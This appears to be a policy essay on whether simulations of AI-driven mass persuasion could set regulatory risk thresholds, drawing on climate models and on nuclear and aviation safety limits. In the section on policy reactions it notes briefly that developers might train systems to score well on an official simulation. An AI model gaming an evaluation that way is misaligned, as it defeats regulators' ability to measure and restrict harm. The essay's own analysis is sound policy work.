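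Suppose a regulator tolerates a one in 10,000 chance per year of some disaster, and competent analysts' estimates range from one in a million to one in a hundred. The limit falls within that range, so the estimates don't show whether the system exceeds it. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that estimates for rare disasters tend to give a broad range rather than a clear line. They advise regulators to leave a margin of safety, but if a regulator acts whenever any analyst's estimate exceeds the limit, its decision always depends on the most pessimistic analyst.

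### From a skilled model to a harmed society

A simulation could replace a single guess about social harm with a series of steps that researchers can examine separately. For mass persuasion, it would have to start from the AI model's ability to persuade and calculate how many people the model reaches, how much each person's beliefs or behavior change, how far the change spreads to others, and how much harm results. A regulator would then compare that harm with a tolerated level. Climate integrated assessment models use a similar series of steps to get from emissions to lost economic output.

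The best evidence is on how much talking with a model changes each person's opinions. In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported experiments in which almost 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The most persuasive setup shifted opinion by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 points among people who had disagreed at the start. Between 36 and 42 percent of the immediate effect remained after a month. Training the models further for persuasion and giving them better instructions increased the effect much more than tailoring arguments to the individual, but also tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

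Hause Lin and colleagues tested persuasion during real election campaigns. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the measured effect of television ads in earlier campaigns. In Canada and Poland in 2025, the shift among opposition voters was about 10 points. The models tested are older than those people use now, so these effects may be out of date. The participants had also agreed to a conversation, whereas outside an experiment people can ignore a chatbot or close the window.

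There is less evidence on how many people a model reaches. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. In the United States, about 5.75 percent of conversations with Claude touched on politics or social issues, 0.51 percent were specifically about elections or voting, and 0.01 percent included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. The broadest group is about 575 times as large as the narrowest, so a modeler would have to decide which conversations could influence a vote. The smallest share is based on a few dozen conversations at most. The figures also count conversations rather than people, and they don't measure how many voters campaigns reach with unsolicited messages written by a model.

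Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and colleagues combined reach and persuasion in a 2025 study. In experiments with more than 10,000 people, they found that chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign ads once voters encountered them. This result is less dramatic than Lin's, though the two teams used different ads for comparison. Their simulations, which included the cost of getting voters' attention, estimated that chatbots could win over a voter for $48 to $74, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. But a campaign could not easily expand the chatbot method to millions of voters. The simulations show that researchers can connect the early steps from chatbot use to social harm, but they stop at persuaded voters and do not estimate the harm itself.

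The least certain step is how far a change spreads from person to person. Experiments with separate volunteers provide little evidence about this, because the participants don't influence one another as friends and colleagues do. Suppose that when a person shifts by one point, the people around them shift by a total of r points, and those people move others in the same proportion. The total effect is then 1/(1 − r) times the direct effect, which is 1.25 times if r is 0.2, twice if r is 0.5, and ten times if r is 0.9. The result is most sensitive to r when r is close to 1, much as estimates of long-run climate damage depend on how much of a loss carries over to the next year. Arguments with friends could also pull people back toward their old views, which would make r negative.

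Social simulations, computer models of many interacting people, are meant to capture this step. In the older kind, the simulated people follow rules written by the modeler. In a well-known model from 2000 by Guillaume Deffuant and colleagues, everyone starts with an opinion between 0 and 1. Pairs meet at random, and if their opinions are close enough, each person moves toward the other. When people listen to anyone within 0.5 of their own view, the population ends up agreeing. When they listen only within 0.2, it typically splits into two camps. The model shows how polarization could arise from a small difference in tolerance, but nobody can look up the correct listening distance for voters in a real country.

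In newer simulations, a language model simulates each person. Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which answered survey questions in each person's place. The model matched participants' answers 85 percent as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. This is good evidence that a model can imitate an individual answering a questionnaire, but it does not show that a thousand such imitations would influence one another as the real people would.

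Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg reviewed simulations of this kind in 2025 and found that checking them against reality was the central unsolved problem. Many researchers had judged their simulations by whether the behavior looked believable. Language models are trained on human writing, so they can produce a believable argument between neighbors even if the simulated town as a whole behaves wrongly. Errors are also harder to trace than in Deffuant's model, because a researcher can read that model's rules but not the reasons for a language model's reply.

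Even a perfect simulation of opinion would not show how harmful a change in opinion is. A shift toward accurate beliefs may be a benefit, and people disagree about which political shifts are harmful. How much harm to tolerate is also a choice, like the discount rate in a climate model. The surveyed experts gave almost equal, moderate support to basing risk thresholds on expert opinion, cost-benefit analysis or the limits used in other dangerous industries.

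A rough calculation shows how quickly uncertainty builds up, even before any estimate of harm. The inputs are invented, though the effects on individuals are similar to those in the experiments. In a cautious case, a model reaches 1 percent of voters and moves them by 2 points, a third of the effect lasts, and the effect does not spread to other people. The average lasting shift across all voters is less than 0.01 points. In a pessimistic case, the model reaches 30 percent of voters and moves them by 10 points, 40 percent of the effect lasts, and conversation between people doubles it. The average shift is then 2.4 points, more than 300 times as large.

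Multiplying the steps also assumes that they are independent. If the people who discuss politics with chatbots are mostly committed partisans, the model may reach many voters but change few minds. Touzet and colleagues note that published estimates of AI risk tend to neglect such dependencies.

None of the AI risk triggers in the developers' frameworks, the EU code or California's law relies on a simulation of this chain. The nearest case is Anthropic's research threshold. On November 10, 2026, the company told investors that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that, according to a document dated one day earlier, Anthropic's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. The two statements are compatible because the document concerns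 a single model, while the statement to investors concerns the company's overall progress. Anthropic therefore used a forecast to declare a threshold met, but the forecast was about the speed of research, not harm to society.

### Two models from economics

Epoch AI, a research group, describes its GATE model as an integrated assessment model of AI. In *GATE* (2025), Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues connect three modules. The first converts investment into "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with software improvements. The second calculates the share of work tasks this compute can automate and the number of digital workers it can supply for them. The third calculates output, consumption and investment, and some of the output pays for more AI. As in DICE, a solver looks for the investment path with the highest present value for the people in the model.

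GATE models the benefits of AI but has no equivalent of the damage function that climate models use to represent the harm from warming. None of its three modules represents misuse, accidents, manipulation or political instability, so the solver never slows AI development to avoid them. Users can add only one side effect of AI research, and it is beneficial. Inventions are valuable to people other than their inventors, which leads companies to invest too little in AI.

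The model does cover one possible source of social harm, job loss. Users can assume that workers whose tasks AI takes over all move to other tasks, or that they leave the labor force for good. But GATE represents all consumers as a single average household, so the gains of AI company owners can hide the losses of displaced workers. Erdil and colleagues also acknowledge that there is still very little evidence for many key parameters, including how easily AI can substitute for human work. GATE is useful for exploring how fast the economy might change, but a regulator could not use it to decide when AI is doing too much harm.

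Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman did include harm in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, first published in 2023. In their model, a new technology makes many sectors of the economy more productive but may be dangerous. Each year without a disaster makes society more confident that it is safe. The best policy is therefore to adopt it gradually, starting with the sectors where misuse would do the least damage, which in effect sets a damage threshold that rises over time.

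An invented example shows how the threshold can move. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the technology is dangerous, and a dangerous technology has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster in any year, so the chance of a disaster in the first year is 2 percent. If adoption would raise a sector's output by 1 percent, the expected gain exceeds the expected loss as long as a disaster would cost less than half a year's output. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is dangerous has fallen to about 8 percent, and the limit on the disaster's cost rises to one and a quarter years' output. The example leaves out an important part of their argument, which is that waiting also makes sense because a sector may be unable to give up the technology after a disaster.

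Acemoglu and Lensman also found that if the damage grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster progress can be a reason to adopt it more slowly, because society has more to lose from a mistake. But their model assumes the size of the damage. The model can show a regulator how to use an estimate of harm, but the estimate would still have to come from a simulation or some other method.

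### One measurement, three triggers

Suppose a simulation has calculated the average shift in opinion across a country, and researchers know how much harm a shift of 2 points causes. The government decides to restrict the AI system if the predicted harm reaches ten times that amount. To apply this rule, it still needs a curve that shows how harm grows with the size of the shift. The table gives the harm for three possible curves, as a multiple of the harm at 2 points.

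| Average shift in opinion | Linear curve | Quadratic curve | Sixth-power curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 2 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 points | 1.5 | 2.3 | 11 |
| 5 points | 2.5 | 6.3 | 244 |
| 10 points | 5 | 25 | 15,625 |
| Shift at which the restriction begins | 20 points | 6.3 points | 2.9 points |

The three curves give the same value at the measured point, but the restriction begins at 20 points on the linear curve, 6.3 on the quadratic and 2.9 on the sixth-power. The same problem arose with Weitzman's damage function and the one in DICE above 3°C.

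In the pessimistic case above, the average shift was 2.4 points, which would not trigger a restriction under any of the curves. If the model reached 37 percent of voters instead of 30, the shift would pass 2.9 points and trigger a restriction under the sixth-power curve. If it reached every voter, the shift would be 8 points, which would also trigger a restriction under the quadratic curve but would still be far below the threshold under the linear one.

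The steeper the curve, the less the government's choice of how much harm to tolerate also affects when the restriction applies. If the government doubled the tolerated level, the restriction would begin at 40 points instead of 20 on the linear curve, but at 3.3 instead of 2.9 on the sixth-power curve. Probably no simulation of opinion could detect that 0.4-point difference.

Researchers can sometimes say which shape is more plausible for a given kind of harm. If a chatbot persuades people to buy a worthless product, twice as many buyers lose about twice as much money, which favors a linear curve. The curve for misinformation about measles vaccines is likely to be steeper, because outbreaks spread much more easily once coverage falls below about 95 percent. In a two-candidate election, harm could jump at a single point. If one candidate leads by 52 percent to 48, persuading 3 percent of voters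 to switch reverses the result, but persuading 1 percent does not. Triggers based on shifts in opinion would therefore need to be set at different levels for shopping, vaccination and voting, and the right level for an election would depend on how close the race was.

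## Which lessons of the climate record carry over to AI?

It is as hard to know how harm grows with shifts in opinion as it is to know how harm grows with warming. In most other respects, a simulation of AI's social effects would start from a weaker position than a climate model. But researchers can run experiments with AI that they can't run with the climate.

### What a climate model has that a social simulation lacks

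The first half of a climate model, from emissions to temperature, uses physical laws such as the conservation of energy, and scientists can check it against more than a century of thermometer readings. Economists who disagreed about the social cost of carbon argued mostly about damage and discounting, not physics. A simulation of mass persuasion has no physical half, because how many people a chatbot reaches, how much it changes their views and how far the change spreads all depend on human behavior. No known law of persuasion holds in every country and decade, so the whole simulation resembles the damage function, the part of climate models with the weakest evidence.

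That comparison is an inference, but *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar contrast for AI catastrophes. Climate scientists measure defined quantities, such as sea level and extinction rates, and project them with tested models, whereas analysts of advanced AI cannot even list the events to which they would assign probabilities. Slow harms such as mass persuasion are easier to name but not much easier to measure.

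The missing physics would also make it harder to work backward from a target, as climate modelers did when they turned a temperature limit into a carbon budget. If a legislature decided that AI must not lower public trust in elections by more than 2 points on a survey scale, no known relationship would let modelers convert that limit into a permitted number of users or conversations.

Climate economists also have a common unit, because they express most harm as lost output. The unit is crude, since a dollar lost by a poor farmer counts the same as a dollar lost by a banker, but it lets them add ruined harvests to flooded houses. There is no similar way to add up AI's effects on trust or on people's ability to make up their own minds. A survey can show that trust has fallen, but not how much lost income that is equivalent to. Such measures can develop over time, though Carpenter and colleagues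 point out that medicine took more than a century to build the vocabulary, tests and reporting systems that let regulators count the harm a drug does. Until AI has something similar, setting a separate limit for each harm would require less guesswork than setting a single limit on their total.

A ton of carbon dioxide will trap heat in 2060 much as it did in 1960, whereas chatbots and their users' habits can change within months. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., September 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 experts on AI, cybersecurity and risk. According to the paper, most current AI risk models show a single moment, with a likely attack and an assumed defense, although attackers and defenders change their methods from month to month. The paper covers catastrophic misuse and loss of control, but the problem probably applies to persuasion too, since voters may grow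 warier of chatbots or come to rely on them more.

People also react to the policy. If a regulator restricts one persuasive chatbot and 60 percent of its users move to an equally persuasive rival, the restriction prevents only 40 percent of the harm. The earlier data used to fit the simulation would contain no record of such a switch. Developers might also train their systems to score well in the official simulation. A carbon tax also changes behavior, but the atmosphere responds only to the resulting emissions. In a social simulation, a reaction to the policy could change every step.

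### Experiments on real users

An AI developer can change its model for a random group of users and compare them with the rest, an experiment that climate scientists cannot run on global warming.

When a model has many users, effects too small for an ordinary study to detect can still be important across the whole population. Suppose a new model moves people's opinions by half a point on a 100-point scale, and individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error is about 2.2 points, so researchers would probably miss the effect. With a million in each group, the margin is 0.07 points. Researchers could also study how opinions spread from person to person by changing the model for some towns and not others, then surveying residents who never use it.

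Jackson and colleagues recommend similar trials as a partial check on risk models. Researchers already measure how much an AI model helps novice hackers complete a challenge, and a modeler can compare the result with the figure assumed for that step in the risk model. Experts at the AI Action Summit in Paris also called studies with human participants crucial, according to the OECD's account of their discussion, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*.

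Trials have limits that adding users would not remove. They can last for months, but a regulator may need to know the effects of ten years of daily use. If a chatbot changes national politics, it also affects the comparison group. A developer also could not ethically tell a million people falsehoods about vaccines to see how many believe them. Even so, a trial can replace an assumption about one step with a measurement, which climate economists can rarely do for the harm from several degrees of warming.

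### The numbers in aviation and nuclear power

Aviation and nuclear regulators have used numerical risk limits for decades. Some of the experts in Paris warned against comparing AI with these industries because AI changes quickly, has many uses and has little data on past accidents. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing limits for it.

The best-known aviation limit is one in a billion per flight hour for a failure that would prevent a safe landing. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, explains its origin. In the 1960s, British officials working on the Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore wanted system faults to cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million hours. Checking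 every hazard against that total proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of the limit, or one in a billion per flight hour.

This rough calculation has lasted because regulators never relied on it alone. Under the British rules, no single failure could be allowed to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure was. The FAA applies the probabilities only to hazards that engineers can control statistically, and a low calculated probability is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The FAA has kept the values since the Concorde because aircraft designed under the combined rules have had an acceptable safety record.

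The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began work on numerical safety goals after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, tried out a set for two years, and adopted the final version in 1986. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* gives the wording and the history. For people living within a mile of a plant, the risk of early death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of their risk from all other accidents. If other accidents killed one person in 2,000 each year, the limit would be one in 2 million. A similar goal covers cancer deaths within ten miles.

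The commission said the goals were not meant to be the sole basis for licensing a plant. In 1990 it judged the estimates still too uncertain to use as licensing standards, and told its staff to use the goals to assess whether the regulations as a whole were strict enough.

Both regulators also left out some human behavior. The FAA considers it infeasible to quantify pilots' errors. The NRC excluded sabotage from its goals because it saw no basis for measuring that risk. Nuclear engineers do estimate some operator errors, but the commissioners agreed that nobody could quantify how well a plant is run the way other risks are quantified. A social simulation would have to predict mostly human behavior. The record of these industries therefore supports numerical limits for AI less than it first appears to, although neither regulator drew that conclusion.

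The NRC also had trouble converting one limit into another. It wanted large releases of radioactive material to happen less than once per million years of reactor operation, as a simpler substitute for the limits on deaths. In 1993 its staff stopped trying to define a "large release" after finding that any definition would make the guideline stricter than the original limits by several powers of ten. A company that converts a tolerated risk into a capability threshold could similarly set the threshold stricter or looser than that risk implies.

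### Who decides how much harm to accept?

The lessons below are inferences from the climate record, checked against nuclear power and aviation. None of these lessons has a track record in AI policy.

A modeler can estimate that a chatbot will move the average voter by 2 points, but cannot determine from the model how large a shift a country should tolerate. Climate models often combined estimates and value judgments in one number, so a reader who saw only the carbon price could not tell how much of it came from evidence and how much from the choice of discount rate. In 1980, the NRC's advisers separated the two tasks, leaving engineers to estimate the risks and describing the setting of limits as predominantly social and political.

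The division is never complete. A modeler who counts lost income but not lost privacy has made a value choice before any legislator sees the results. According to the OECD account, expressing a threshold as a probability can hide how much it depends on such judgments. Modelers can reduce the problem by publishing results for several choices, as Barrage and Nordhaus did with discount rates, but someone still has to decide which choices to show.

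An accountable public body should therefore decide how much harm to tolerate, and modelers should compare ways of staying within that limit. Britain follows this pattern when it sets carbon prices consistent with its emissions targets. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* says that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk for nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines, while AI companies mostly govern themselves.

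Comparing policies usually requires less accuracy than estimating total harm. Jackson and colleagues note that two models can give very different figures for yearly damage and still rank the same safeguard best. But a shared ranking does not show that any safeguard keeps harm below a limit. Suppose one model predicts harm of 2, 3 and 4 units under three safeguards, while another predicts 20, 30 and 40. The first safeguard is best in both models, but if the limit is 10 units, all three safeguards meet it in the first model and none does in the second.

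A public body can also come under political pressure. Participants in the workshop liked the idea of an AI counterpart to the IPCC, which would compare independently built models and report an overall view. But they thought the IPCC's need for consensus had exposed it to pressure from governments that preferred low estimates, and Jackson and colleagues expect AI developers to push for low estimates too. Climate researchers have also erred toward high estimates. For example, many of them treated RCP8.5 as the expected future for years.

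People may also misread a limit as the point where safety ends. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner new to AI safety, describes this happening with 1.5°C. The limit gave campaigners something to hold governments to, but many people came to see it as a cliff edge. After 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, campaigners had to explain that they had not lost and that every fraction of a degree still mattered.

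An AI trigger has a sharp cutoff by design, though a regulator could soften it by using two levels. The NRC's advisers proposed this in 1980 for delayed cancer deaths, with a goal of fewer than two deaths per 10 billion kilowatt-hours a plant generated and an upper limit of ten. An AI regulator could require more testing at the lower level and restrict the system only at the higher one.

### Several estimates, and a date for revising them

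A trigger should not depend on a single estimate of harm, because the study behind it may be retracted, as happened with a damage study that the central banks' network had to warn users about. Jackson and colleagues recommend using several models with different assumptions. Analysts can be more confident when the results agree, and can use any differences to see which assumptions matter most.

Agreement among models is weak evidence when they share a mistake. For example, most current AI risk models treat the steps of an attack as independent, although a language model that is good at one step is often good at the others. In a five-step attack where each step succeeds half the time, the chance of completing all five is about 3 percent if the steps are independent, but 50 percent if they always succeed or fail together. Ten models that assume independence would all give 3 percent.

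Social simulations could also share errors if they are all built on language models. Jackson and colleagues worry about using language models in place of human experts to estimate risk, because the tool is then the same kind of system as the one it assesses. Simulated voters raise a similar problem. If language models exaggerate how easily people change their minds, every simulation built on them may do so too, however many a regulator runs.

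Several workshop participants thought that current risk models probably give a lower bound, since analysts can cover only some of the ways AI could do harm. If that is right, and the models do not overestimate the harms they cover, an estimate above the tolerated level is a reason to act. But an estimate below that level does not show that the system is safe, because the missing harms could bring the total above it. A developer should not be able to use a low estimate as proof of compliance.

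The rules should specify in advance when a regulator's number will be revised and by whom. Changes of president moved the US social cost of carbon more than new evidence did. A number can also go out of date if nobody revises it. According to the LessWrong post *upper bounds on tolerable risk*, the absolute figures derived from the NRC's goals still use accident and cancer rates from the 1980s. If the accident rate had halved since then, a limit meant to equal 0.1 percent of it would now equal 0.2 percent of the current rate.

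Workshop participants generally wanted thresholds to be revised in response to new evidence, not only on fixed dates. A much more capable model, a new kind of attack or the failure of a central assumption would each be a reason for revision. But somebody has to judge whether the evidence is strong enough, and a company about to cross a threshold has a strong incentive to argue that the threshold is out of date. A fixed date is harder to manipulate but may come too late. A regulator could combine the two, with a yearly review and a published list of events that require an earlier one. The reviewers should not work for the companies whose systems they might restrict. A later government could still abolish the threshold.

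### When there is no number

The Ninth Circuit took the view that giving a harm no value amounts to valuing it at zero, and the same applies to AI. A developer that leaves mass persuasion out of every risk trigger is choosing how much harm to accept, even if its only reason was that nobody could measure that harm.

Regulators can address a risk without a usable estimate of its probability, as nuclear power and aviation show. The NRC had no estimate for the risk of sabotage but still intended to do everything necessary to keep it very low. The FAA has no usable probability for many evacuation scenarios, so it requires particular design features or reliability tests for some cabin safety equipment. In all five industries that Touzet and colleagues examined, including finance and submarine operations, regulators or operators combine fixed requirements with probability estimates.

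An unmeasured harm therefore has an effective weight of zero only if no other rule covers it. A legislature could require chatbots to identify themselves when they contact voters, even if nobody has estimated the harm from those that do not. Developers' limited understanding of their own models is a serious obstacle to a rule such as "the model must never deceive anyone", but a smaller obstacle to rules about where and how a company may use the model. But without any estimate of harm, nobody can tell whether a fixed rule prevents enough of it to justify the restriction.

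### Will people read scenarios as forecasts?

Calling an AI projection a scenario is unlikely to stop people from treating it as a forecast, as many did with RCP8.5.

Some scenarios are much harder to misread as predictions because they are so specific. Carpenter and colleagues describe an exercise in which the US terrorism insurance program asked insurers to imagine a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta. The scenario specified the hour, the amount of explosive, the radioactive material and the wind direction. Insurers had to estimate only what they would lose if it happened.

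Carpenter and colleagues want to do the same for AI catastrophes. One team would write detailed accounts of possible disasters, and independent insurance underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each. Readers could then dispute an existing estimate rather than having to make their own. But the team can write only about disasters it has imagined. A vivid story can also seem more likely than a vague one, although each added detail makes it less likely. Slow harms, such as declining trust, are harder to describe because they don't happen at a specific place and time.

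### A flawed estimate or none?

People who favor explicit estimates argue that officials make a judgment about harm whether or not they write it down. Touzet and colleagues say scenarios without estimates cannot support decisions about trade-offs. The NRC's advisers took a similar view in 1987. They listed serious faults in nuclear risk estimates, including variable data, poorly understood physics and accidents that analysts had overlooked. They still thought regulators and companies would make more balanced and consistent decisions with the goals and estimates than without them.

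Critics of false precision worry that a number can persuade people more than it should. Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) gives the example of two nuclear plants in Tennessee, Sequoyah and Watts Bar, which have the same design and owner. Analysts first calculated that Watts Bar was about 13 times as likely as Sequoyah to have an accident, then revised this to twice as likely. A more detailed model does not necessarily help. Participants in the AI workshop doubted that complex models were worthwhile when data were poor, because the results could look accurate while depending on weak assumptions.

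The Tennessee figures support both sides. An inspector with time to visit only one of the plants would have chosen Watts Bar with either the original or the corrected estimate, so even the bad estimate was useful for setting priorities. Analysts could also correct it because they had a calculation to check, which is harder to do with an official's unstated impression. But if a law had required closing any plant more than five times as risky as its sister plant, Watts Bar would have shut down because of the first calculation, and the second would have shown that the law never applied to it.
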